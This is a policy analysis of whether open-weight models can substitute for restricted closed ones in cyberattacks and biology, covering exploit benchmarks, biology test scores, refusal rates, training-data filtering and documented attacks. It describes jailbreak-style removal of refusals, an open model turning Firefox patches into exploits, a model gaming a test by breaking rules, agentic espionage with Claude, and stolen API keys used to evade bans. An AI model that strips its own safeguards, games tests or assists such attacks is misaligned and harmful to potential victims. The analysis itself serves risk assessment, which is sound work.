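| 0.1% | 30 | 3 | 15 |

The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably well below two thirds, because the corrected FreeBSD function still looks a lot like the flawed one and Fort thinks AISLE's prompt may have encouraged the models to find something. But flaws are so rare in this example that even a tool with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 20 false alerts for each real one.

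Running the same model again would not help much, because three of the models AISLE tested made the same mistake in all three runs. Asking a second model might help, since GPT-OSS-120b would have cleared the corrected function. But GPT-OSS-120b also raised a false alarm about simple, safe code that the smaller GPT-OSS-20b judged correctly.

This problem also occurs outside toy examples. According to *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, the paper behind CyberGym reports 759 crashes, from which manual checks confirmed only nine new flaws.

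### Whole files and single functions

Another security company, Semgrep, tested part of the search that AISLE had skipped. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes two experiments with five models. One gave each model the whole file containing the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, and the other gave it only the function containing the flaw. The table shows in how many of eight runs a model's main finding was at least partly the right flaw.

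| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 | At most 7 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus (open, according to Semgrep) | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 or 8 |

The ranges reflect inconsistencies in some of Semgrep's counts. In one run, DeepSeek R1 described the OpenBSD flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

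When given the whole file, the models succeeded in three of 80 runs. Searching one file was much easier than the search Mythos Preview carried out, because a file is a tiny part of an operating system. The two models that Semgrep calls open source did about as badly as the three closed ones, so the test is evidence that Mythos Preview is ahead of the other models, but not that closed models in general are ahead of open ones.

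But Semgrep used one simple prompt. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* got very different results from two of the same closed models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Vidoc had the model divide each file into sections, then had a separate AI agent examine each one, with access to the rest of the code. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. In Semgrep's whole-file runs, it had never reported either flaw as its main finding. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw three times but never found the OpenBSD one.

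Both models also found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run. They only partly reproduced two more of Anthropic's examples, in the video software FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL. In the best wolfSSL run, the model found the code that lacked a check but gave the wrong account of which check was missing and why it mattered.

Vidoc also sells security software, and it had chosen the files in advance. It reports that scanning a file cost less than $30, so scanning a program with 10,000 files could still cost up to $300,000. Vidoc does not report how many false alarms came with the correct findings, and it did not try to build exploits. Both models are closed, so they also serve defenders better than attackers as substitutes for the restricted model.

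Open-weight models also seem to benefit from better workflows. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that these models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, matched Opus throughout. An attacker might therefore succeed with an open-weight model that failed when a regulator tested it with a simple prompt.

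### Whether Mythos Preview was a leap

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether people had overstated the abilities of the Mythos models. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had put the two models level, partly because testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

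Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws published was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. In an update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 published in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of free model use to Project Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for that much searching.

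Mythos's results on curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, suggest that other AI tools might have found what Mythos did. Curl's developers had already used several AI tools on the code. Mythos reported five problems, one of which was a real but minor security flaw. The lead developer saw no evidence that it had found more than earlier tools could.

Even so, five reports about an entire codebase are very few to check. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery comes largely from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. Its skill at exploits probably helps, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. A substitute that is weaker at exploitation is therefore also worse at discovery, because it finds the same flaws but leaves people to sort them from the false alarms.

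If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of other closed models, as Epoch AI estimates, and open-weight models trail those models by the four to seven months that AISI measured, an open-weight model should match it roughly between March and June 2027. The evidence so far points to an earlier date, since Fasano and colleagues and AISI found that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro already match the Mythos models in some respects. Open-weight developers may have caught up unusually fast, or these tests may not measure some of the abilities that put Mythos Preview ahead.

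### AISLE's record with unknown flaws

AISLE's better answer to its critics is its record of finding flaws that nobody had pointed out to it. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts more than 200 published flaws found with the company's system, which runs on widely available models or models derived from open ones. The figures come from public security notices, in which the software's developers confirm each flaw and credit whoever reported it.

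Those notices credit Anthropic and AISLE with finding three FreeBSD flaws each. AISLE found its three after the flaw Anthropic showcased had been fixed. The April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, credits AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of the same five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

This answers the objection about selected code, and it largely answers the one about false alarms, since developers accepted the reports. It does not fairly measure what each model can do. Fort acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how thoroughly Anthropic searched OpenSSL, and that either company may have findings it has not yet published. With totals of only three and three, a single new notice would change the result.

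The comparison is also between Mythos and AISLE's whole system, which includes specially trained models, several stages of filtering and the staff's expertise. An attacker can download an open-weight model but not that system. A well-funded group could build something similar, but a beginner probably could not.

Fort does not claim that AISLE matches Mythos at writing exploits, so the record is mostly evidence about defenders. When a regulator suspends a model like Mythos 5, defenders who can buy or build a system like AISLE's lose less than they might fear.

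### From published fixes to working exploits

Epoch AI later tested an open-weight model on exploits. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive the updated browser. During this *patch gap*, attackers can study a fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using. In the past, few attackers managed this because it took expertise and time.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, giving it only information that was public when each version came out. The model built working exploits for all six, at about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Neither Z.ai nor the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

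This is much stronger evidence of substitution than AISLE's original test. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla's public notes present the fixes as ordinary improvements, and that GLM-5.3 identified the security-related ones on its own. A false alarm could not count as a success because the exploit had to work against the browser. GLM-5.3 also could not have learned the answers in training, since Z.ai published its weights on 28 August, before any of these versions came out.

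A published fix is still a large hint, so finding a flaw without one is harder. But for the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough. The model also had to use an unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered in every attempt. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

The $1,000 covers only the final runs. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building and testing a realistic offline copy of the environment. A first-time attacker would probably spend something in between. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success, but they warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

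They did not give a restricted model the same task, so their result cannot be used to estimate counterfactual uplift. Anthropic did compare a restricted model, Mythos Preview, with other models on the same task, but none of them was open-weight. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that, with their safeguards off, Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. Mythos Preview's success rate was 33 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, but with only 18 flaws, the rough 95% interval is 6 to 60 points.

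GLM-5.3's six out of six and Mythos Preview's eight out of 18 come from different tests, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 did better. In Epoch AI's test, the model could choose among all the corrections and needed only one working exploit per version, while Anthropic scored each correction separately. According to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic's test also used only the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, so the models didn't have to get past the full browser's protections.

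Fast patching matters more when attackers can build exploits quickly. Suppose a fix becomes public five days before users get the update. No users are exposed if an attacker needs three weeks to build an exploit, but all of them are exposed for four days if the attacker needs only one day. Cutting the wait for the update to two and a half days would reduce that exposure to a day and a half.

Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. They advise developers to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. According to KIberblick, they worry most about internet routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. Keeping source code secret may not help for long, because Mythos Preview also built eight complete exploits from 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source. It is not known whether an open-weight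 model can do the same.

Fast exploits also reduce the benefit of giving a restricted model to vetted defenders. Each flaw those defenders find leads to a patch, which an attacker with a downloaded model can now use to attack users who haven't received it. A regulator estimating how much vetted access improves software security should subtract these attacks, which could be numerous for products that update slowly.

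### What a fair test needs

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc could not run Mythos Preview. They compared the models they tested with Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview's best finds, and any model looks better on its best finds than on a typical task. A fair test runs both models on the same targets, including some on which the restricted model may fail.

Both models should start with the same information, ideally a complete program with no hint about where to look. The flaws should have become public only after both models finished training. Testers also have to count false alarms and the hours people spend checking them.

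Both models should also get the same budget, measured in money rather than number of attempts. It makes sense to report results at several budgets, because a criminal with $1,000 and a government with $10 million might reach quite different conclusions about whether the open-weight model is good enough.

Equal budgets don't make a comparison fair if the testers know how to use only one of the models well. Opus 4.6 went from no successes to three out of three on the same flaw when a different team designed the workflow. Testers should run each model in the harness that suits it best, and should also give the open-weight model the further training an attacker could give it.

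The tests should measure end-to-end success, meaning that a model given only the program produces a working exploit. Testers should run the exploit on a fresh machine, since Pogorelec reported that GLM-5.3 reached some of its answers in another test by breaking the rules. It also helps to record how far each failed attempt got, as CAISI does on ExploitBench.

Given the success rates that Anthropic found for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, such a test would need about 130 flaws to narrow the interval to 10 points either way. At $1,000 an attempt, one attempt per flaw with each of two models would cost about $260,000. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI are best placed to run the test, because they can get access to restricted models and do not sell a competing product.

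## What open models can do in biology

A regulator can't assume that the 4-to-7-month lag AISI measured in cyber also applies to biology, because a model's biological abilities are harder to test. A tester can usually find out in minutes whether an exploit takes control of the target machine. A model can write a convincing plan for a laboratory procedure, but to learn whether the plan works, somebody has to buy the materials, find a laboratory with the right equipment and spend days or weeks on the work. Even a correct plan can fail when an inexperienced person carries it out.

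Developers can train a model on millions of programming tasks because a computer marks the answers. Much practical biology lacks such a quick check and depends on experience that nobody has written down, so open-weight developers who catch up in programming may not catch up in biology at the same speed. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still describes the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

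Some laboratory work is becoming a matter of writing software, though. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write instructions for a liquid-handling robot. A person set up the robot and passed error messages back to the model, and the robot assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three experiments.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

The best example of how to compare open and closed AI in biology is a study OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, then compared it with models that were already available. They assumed an attacker who had expertise in AI and computing worth millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

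They first trained the model not to refuse unsafe requests. It then refused almost none, and its general ability did not suffer. Next they trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking. They did not release either version.

The comparison models were o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, and three open-weight ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. These are the results of OpenAI's own four biology tests:

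| Test | Expert level | Did gpt-oss reach it? | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Yes | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | No | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | No | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | No | Worse | Significantly better |

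SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the retrained gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The hacking version gained much less. It was 3 points behind o3 on professional-level security challenges, and no model could complete any of the five simulated networks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there was nothing to gain from removing refusals. Most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

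Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not advance it substantially. That conclusion depended partly on timing. When SecureBio did its tests, DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open-weight model, and the retrained gpt-oss beat it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out before the study was finished, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as competitive with the retrained gpt-oss.

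OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in this result. It did ask outside experts to review the method, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The main flaw in the comparison is that Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model. They therefore underestimated the other open-weight models and probably overstated what gpt-oss would add, so correcting the flaw would probably strengthen OpenAI's conclusion.

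A regulator considering whether to restrict a model could retrain the best open-weight alternative as an attacker might, then compare the two.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Other developers have since made the same kind of argument, comparing their models with gpt-oss and others. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found the company's open-weight model no better at biology than gpt-oss and two other models. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American company, compared the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others and judged its added biological risk immaterial. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of such small steps could add up to a dangerous level.

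Reflection AI's comparison is also the broadest recent set of biology scores for open-weight models. It used tests from SecureBio, which has published scores for closed models on them. The table compares the best open-weight score on each of three tests with the scores of two OpenAI models. SecureBio tested the first, GPT-5.5, just before its release in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the second, which OpenAI gave to a limited group in June.

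| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% | 60% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% | 68% |
| Work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% | 64.7% | – |

On a fourth test, which covers virology, GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models with 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, but the two models' scores are hard to compare because GPT-5.5's version included questions with images, which Reflection AI left out. The pathogen scores are also hard to compare, because Reflection AI used a version of the pathogen test from July, after SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5.

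The other two tests allow a rough estimate of the lag. In molecular biology, Kimi K3 was ahead of GPT-5.5 and less than a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a lag of about one month as of July 2026, when UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3. On rare expert knowledge, Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2, which was right on 56.2% of the questions it attempted. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, so the lag is at least seven months. Eleven months after GPT-5.2's release, none of the 13 open-weight models in the November comparison had matched it on this test.

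The lag could be anywhere from one month to more than seven, which is too wide a range to help much in setting the length of a restriction, and even that range is uncertain. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the rare-knowledge questions. If those refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 47% and Kimi K3 has already caught up. Scores also vary with the version and the set-up. In SecureBio's later report, GPT-5.6 Sol scores about nine points above GPT-5.5 on rare knowledge, which would put GPT-5.5 at roughly 59% rather than 53.2%.

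A better estimate would need one organisation to test open and closed models on the same questions, with the same settings and without refusals. SecureBio is well placed to do this because it runs a public dashboard with a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index. The tests would also need to include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is missing from Reflection AI's comparison, and questions with images, which make up 172 of the 279 in the current virology test. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 can't replace these tests because it scores the model's cyber ability but not its biology ability.

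Open-weight models seem to be further behind on long tasks than on answering questions. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested eight models on 25 tasks drawn from biomedical studies too recent for the models to have learned the results. Given the data and tools to analyse it, the four closed models passed 89% of the tasks on average, and the four open-weight models passed 70%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81.3%, while the three best closed models each passed more than 93%. The tasks were ordinary research, but a long misuse attempt would require some of the same skills.

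*BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that open-weight models often built a workable analysis but failed more often than closed models to deliver the finished result. It suggested that they were worse at planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. Open-weight developers are working hard to improve these general skills, so this part of the gap could close without any new biological knowledge.

### Why answering a question is not the same as helping

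CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI tested, and in more detail. CAISI states that the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed but completely wrong answer could score well. The result therefore does not show that GLM-5.2 is more dangerous.

The test also compares models as an ordinary user would encounter them. The US models had their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would on someone's own computer. The result therefore shows which model will answer questions about a dangerous subject, but not which contains more knowledge of it.

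*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested how willing 52 models were to answer 398 questions that the researchers thought a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%, while GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% and DeepSeek V3.1 refused 5.6%. As in CAISI's test, a wrong or incomplete answer still counted as an answer.

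These rates are not very stable. When Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's fell by 15. Reflection AI later used the same questions with different AI graders and measured 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 64.6% for Beam.

A single permissive model lets people get around many of the other models' refusals. DeepSeek V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. But DeepSeek V3.1 is an old model, and nobody checked whether its answers were right. A person who asks it everything Claude refuses will get many answers, but some of them will probably be useless.

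In the formula for prevented harm, a model's willingness to answer affects the share of attempts that get usable help, and its accuracy affects the chance of success. Suppose a closed model is right 60% of the time but refuses 95% of dangerous questions, while an open-weight model is right 50% of the time and answers everything. An ordinary user gets right answers to 3% of dangerous questions from the closed model and 50% from the open one, so that user would lose almost nothing if the closed model were restricted. Someone who can reliably get past the closed model's safeguards gets right answers to 60%, and would lose 10 percentage points by switching to the open model.

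A capable attacker can remove an open-weight substitute's refusals, so a regulator should assume that the model will answer and focus on whether its answers are correct.

Counting refusals can also underestimate how much a model helps. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then offered an "alternative" containing much of what the user had asked for.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

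If developers could train a model that is good at everything except dangerous biology, open-weight models could keep improving without becoming better substitutes for a restricted model in that area. Filtering the training data comes closer to producing such a model than any other safeguard built into the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), joint research involving AISI, provides the strongest evidence for filtering training data. The researchers removed text about dual-use biology (work that can serve both medicine and weapons) before training. The resulting models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. Their scores on those questions stayed low through 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of text.

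That is a lot of text for a hobbyist to collect, but little for an AI company. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 79,000 times as much. The result therefore shows that filtering makes recovery difficult enough to stop many attackers, but it doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Low test scores also don't prove that the ability is gone, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out.

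OpenAI had less success when it filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. Training on half of a large literature may be enough to teach a model most of what is in the other half.

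In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) take the two results to mean that filtering can work, depending on how a developer does it. They think it works best for removing a whole field of science and less well for niche topics. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used under 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need much stricter filters.

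A filtered model can also still use information from documents it is given. In the gpt-oss study, most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. An attacker who gives a filtered model the right papers may recover part of the knowledge the filter removed, but must first know which papers to look for.

Open-weight models don't have to become dangerous in biology as they improve. Whether they do depends on their developers, and one capable unfiltered model is enough to substitute for a restricted one. Reflection AI filtered Beam's training text for personal data and sexual material, but put off filtering for particular harms until future models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test.

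### Specialised biological models

Some AI models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and generate new sequences or predict a protein's shape. Many are open-weight. They don't replace a chatbot, because they can't explain a procedure to a beginner, but an expert could use them for design work that might otherwise need a restricted general model.

More often, people use the two kinds of model together. A general model can write the code that runs a specialised one, then check and refine the results. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that this lets experts test far more designs than before, and that general models can also help people remove the safeguards from open specialised models. Restricting the best general model could therefore make open design tools somewhat harder to use. How much harder depends on whether an open-weight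 general model can run them almost as well.

Developers of specialised models have also tried filtering their training data, for example by leaving out dangerous pathogens. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. The *Deep Ignorance* result for language models may not apply to these models, because one that has learned how thousands of related viruses work has probably learned much about the missing ones.

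NTI expects differences in access to data to widen the gap between open and proprietary models. A restriction on a specialised model trained on private laboratory data might then stay effective for longer than one on a chatbot, because other developers couldn't get the data they would need to build a substitute.

### What high scores say about real help

One interpretation is that open-weight models already help nearly as much as closed ones. The best of them beat human experts on all four SecureBio tests and come within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol in molecular biology. Some evidence suggests that such knowledge is useful. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with only the internet, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written plans were feasible. If test scores are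 a good guide to how much a model helps, restricting a closed model prevents little harm from anyone who can run Kimi K3.

The other reading is that the tests are a poor guide to laboratory success with either model. By 2025 the best models scored well above PhD-level experts on AISI's biology questions, yet novices who used such models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those who did not.

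Reflection AI also ran a small trial comparing two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. Twenty people without scientific training, ten with each model, had five hours to plan work on a dangerous virus, on paper only. Seventeen scored zero. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that because it was far too small and had no group without AI. It does suggest that a model can score 60% on questions about pathogens and still leave most beginners without a usable plan.

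Restrictions could still prevent harm under the second reading. A model that doesn't help anyone does no harm, but if scores poorly predict how much a model helps, two models with similar scores could differ a lot in practice. A restricted model might be the first to get a beginner through the laboratory work, while a regulator looking only at question tests would see a gap of a few points.

For novices, the first reading's conclusion still seems more likely to hold for now, because their main obstacle is practical work and no test has shown a closed model overcoming it. Experts, however, already have the practical skill, and they could make the most use of rare knowledge and long analyses, where the closed models' lead is largest. SecureBio's specialists thought GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human judgement. If restricting a closed model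 prevents biological harm in 2026, it probably does so mainly by denying help to a small number of trained people. The large trials have recruited novices, so they don't measure how much trained people would lose by switching to an open-weight model.

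## Which models attackers use, and what they do when access is cut

A regulator has to look at real attacks to learn whether attackers would switch from a restricted model to an open-weight one, because tests can show only whether the open-weight model could replace the restricted one. In the threat reports of 2025 and 2026, most attackers used closed models, and some used closed and open-weight models together. Those who needed more access often stole it. None of these reports includes follow-up data on how many banned users switched models and how many gave up.

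### Documented cases

The largest sample is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper also describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself and broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries.

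Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found four more groups, active from May to August, whose servers were open to anyone on the web. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises what was on those servers. *CARLIY0S*, by the security company Straiker, describes an attack on Latin American banks.

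| Attacker | Models | Weights | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected state spies, November 2025 | Claude | Closed | Anthropic cut it off; later use unknown |
| Suspected Russian spies targeting Ukraine | Claude | Closed | Anthropic cut it off; later use unknown |
| Chinese-speaking group with about 50 targets | Claude | Closed | Anthropic banned the accounts and watched for related ones |
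| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters collective | Claude | Closed | Used victims' accounts as well; Anthropic banned their own |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Claude and others | Closed; others unknown | Ran for a month on stolen access |
| Russian-speaking criminal attacking AI companies | Claude | Closed | Switched to victims' accounts |
| Chinese influence operator | ChatGPT and others | Closed; others unknown | OpenAI banned the accounts |
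| Group that attacked Argentine health care | Claude, DeepSeek | Both | No ban reported |
| Group that attacked Brazilian and Colombian governments | Claude, DeepSeek | Both | Had other AI tools ready as fallbacks |
| CyberCartel, attacking banks | Grok, Kimi, Claude | Both | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda, linked to China | DeepSeek and one unnamed model | Open; other unknown | No ban reported |
| Storm-0940, aligned with China | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |

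Vapor Panda's campaign is the largest of these attacks to rely mainly on an open-weight model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. These are CrowdStrike's findings, and neither account cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

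ARTEX is a free program that directs several AI agents in an attack. According to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), Microsoft says Storm-0940 used it too, against the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations.

An attacker who uses DeepSeek may be using the company's own service rather than a downloaded copy. No case in the table is a confirmed example of an attacker running downloaded weights on private machines.

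### What attackers do after a ban

Many attackers who are cut off regain access to the same model. Companies that build products on Claude use API keys, which are codes that let a program use a paid account. Thieves look for keys that have leaked. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Other attackers buy access from resellers, some of whom trade in stolen keys.

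Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers who get anonymous premium access through intermediaries or use software to register one account after another. Even Xanthorox, which criminals buy as an AI model without safeguards, relies on commercial models, according to a summary of Google's February report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

Some attackers whose accounts are banned regain access with stolen keys. This wouldn't work after a suspension, which takes the model away from everyone, including the keys' owners. Records of bans therefore probably understate how many attackers would try an open-weight model if the model were suspended.

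Some attackers prepare for losing access to a model. The group that attacked Brazilian and Colombian government targets reached Claude through a Chinese intermediary and had set up other AI tools as fallbacks. If Anthropic had cut off that route, the group could have switched to another model with little delay.

Influence operations also combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had disrupted it, and used it to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations.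 The refusal evidently didn't stop an effort of that size, but this doesn't prove that anyone took the refused plan to another model.

One case suggests that open-weight models don't fully substitute for closed ones. The Russian-speaking criminal in the table attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed. Open-weight models were free, so he must have thought a better closed model was worth a lot of effort, though he may have wanted to sell the access.

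Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been public for only about two months by then, and Mythos 5 was open only to vetted partners.

### What the records miss

Anthropic can study what people do with Claude, and OpenAI can study what they do with ChatGPT, but nobody can study what people type into a model on their own machine. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that sophisticated attackers may choose open models for this reason.

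This can distort the record. Suppose 500 attackers use closed models and 500 use downloaded open-weight ones. The closed providers catch 100 of their users, and outside investigators catch another 10 from each group. The public record then contains 110 attackers on closed models and 10 on open-weight ones. Only one recorded case in 12 involves an open-weight model, although half of all attackers use one.

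When investigators find an attack, they may not be able to tell which AI model the attackers used. Google found criminals with an exploit for a flaw that the software's developer did not know about. It was highly confident that they had used AI, partly because the code contained an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, but it did not say which model it was.

Records from attackers' own servers avoid part of this problem, because investigators can see every model used there. On the servers CrowdStrike examined, the models were mostly versions of Claude, with some DeepSeek. This is better evidence that attackers preferred closed models in mid-2026 than Anthropic's bans, however many there are.

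It still covers only four groups, all of them careless enough to leave their servers open. An attacker who runs a private model to avoid being watched is probably more careful. The small number of recorded attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### Why attackers kept using closed models

Timing is part of the answer, because Anthropic's cases and CrowdStrike's four groups all date from August or earlier, and Z.ai only published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence of what attackers do once an open-weight model that strong is available.

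Weaker open-weight models were available, though, and the group that attacked Argentine health care used one of them. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside Claude Opus 4.5, which had done about as well as V4 Pro on AISI's narrow tasks but better on the long simulated attack. The group had a Claude agent supervise the attack while another agent carried out the steps, which suggests that it valued Claude for planning. The open model GLM-5.3 has narrowed the gap on long attacks but not closed it. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the company's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

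Model quality can't be the whole explanation, because the four groups nearly always used older models. They also used no new exploits and mostly took advantage of basic security mistakes, and an open-weight model a few months behind should be good enough for that.

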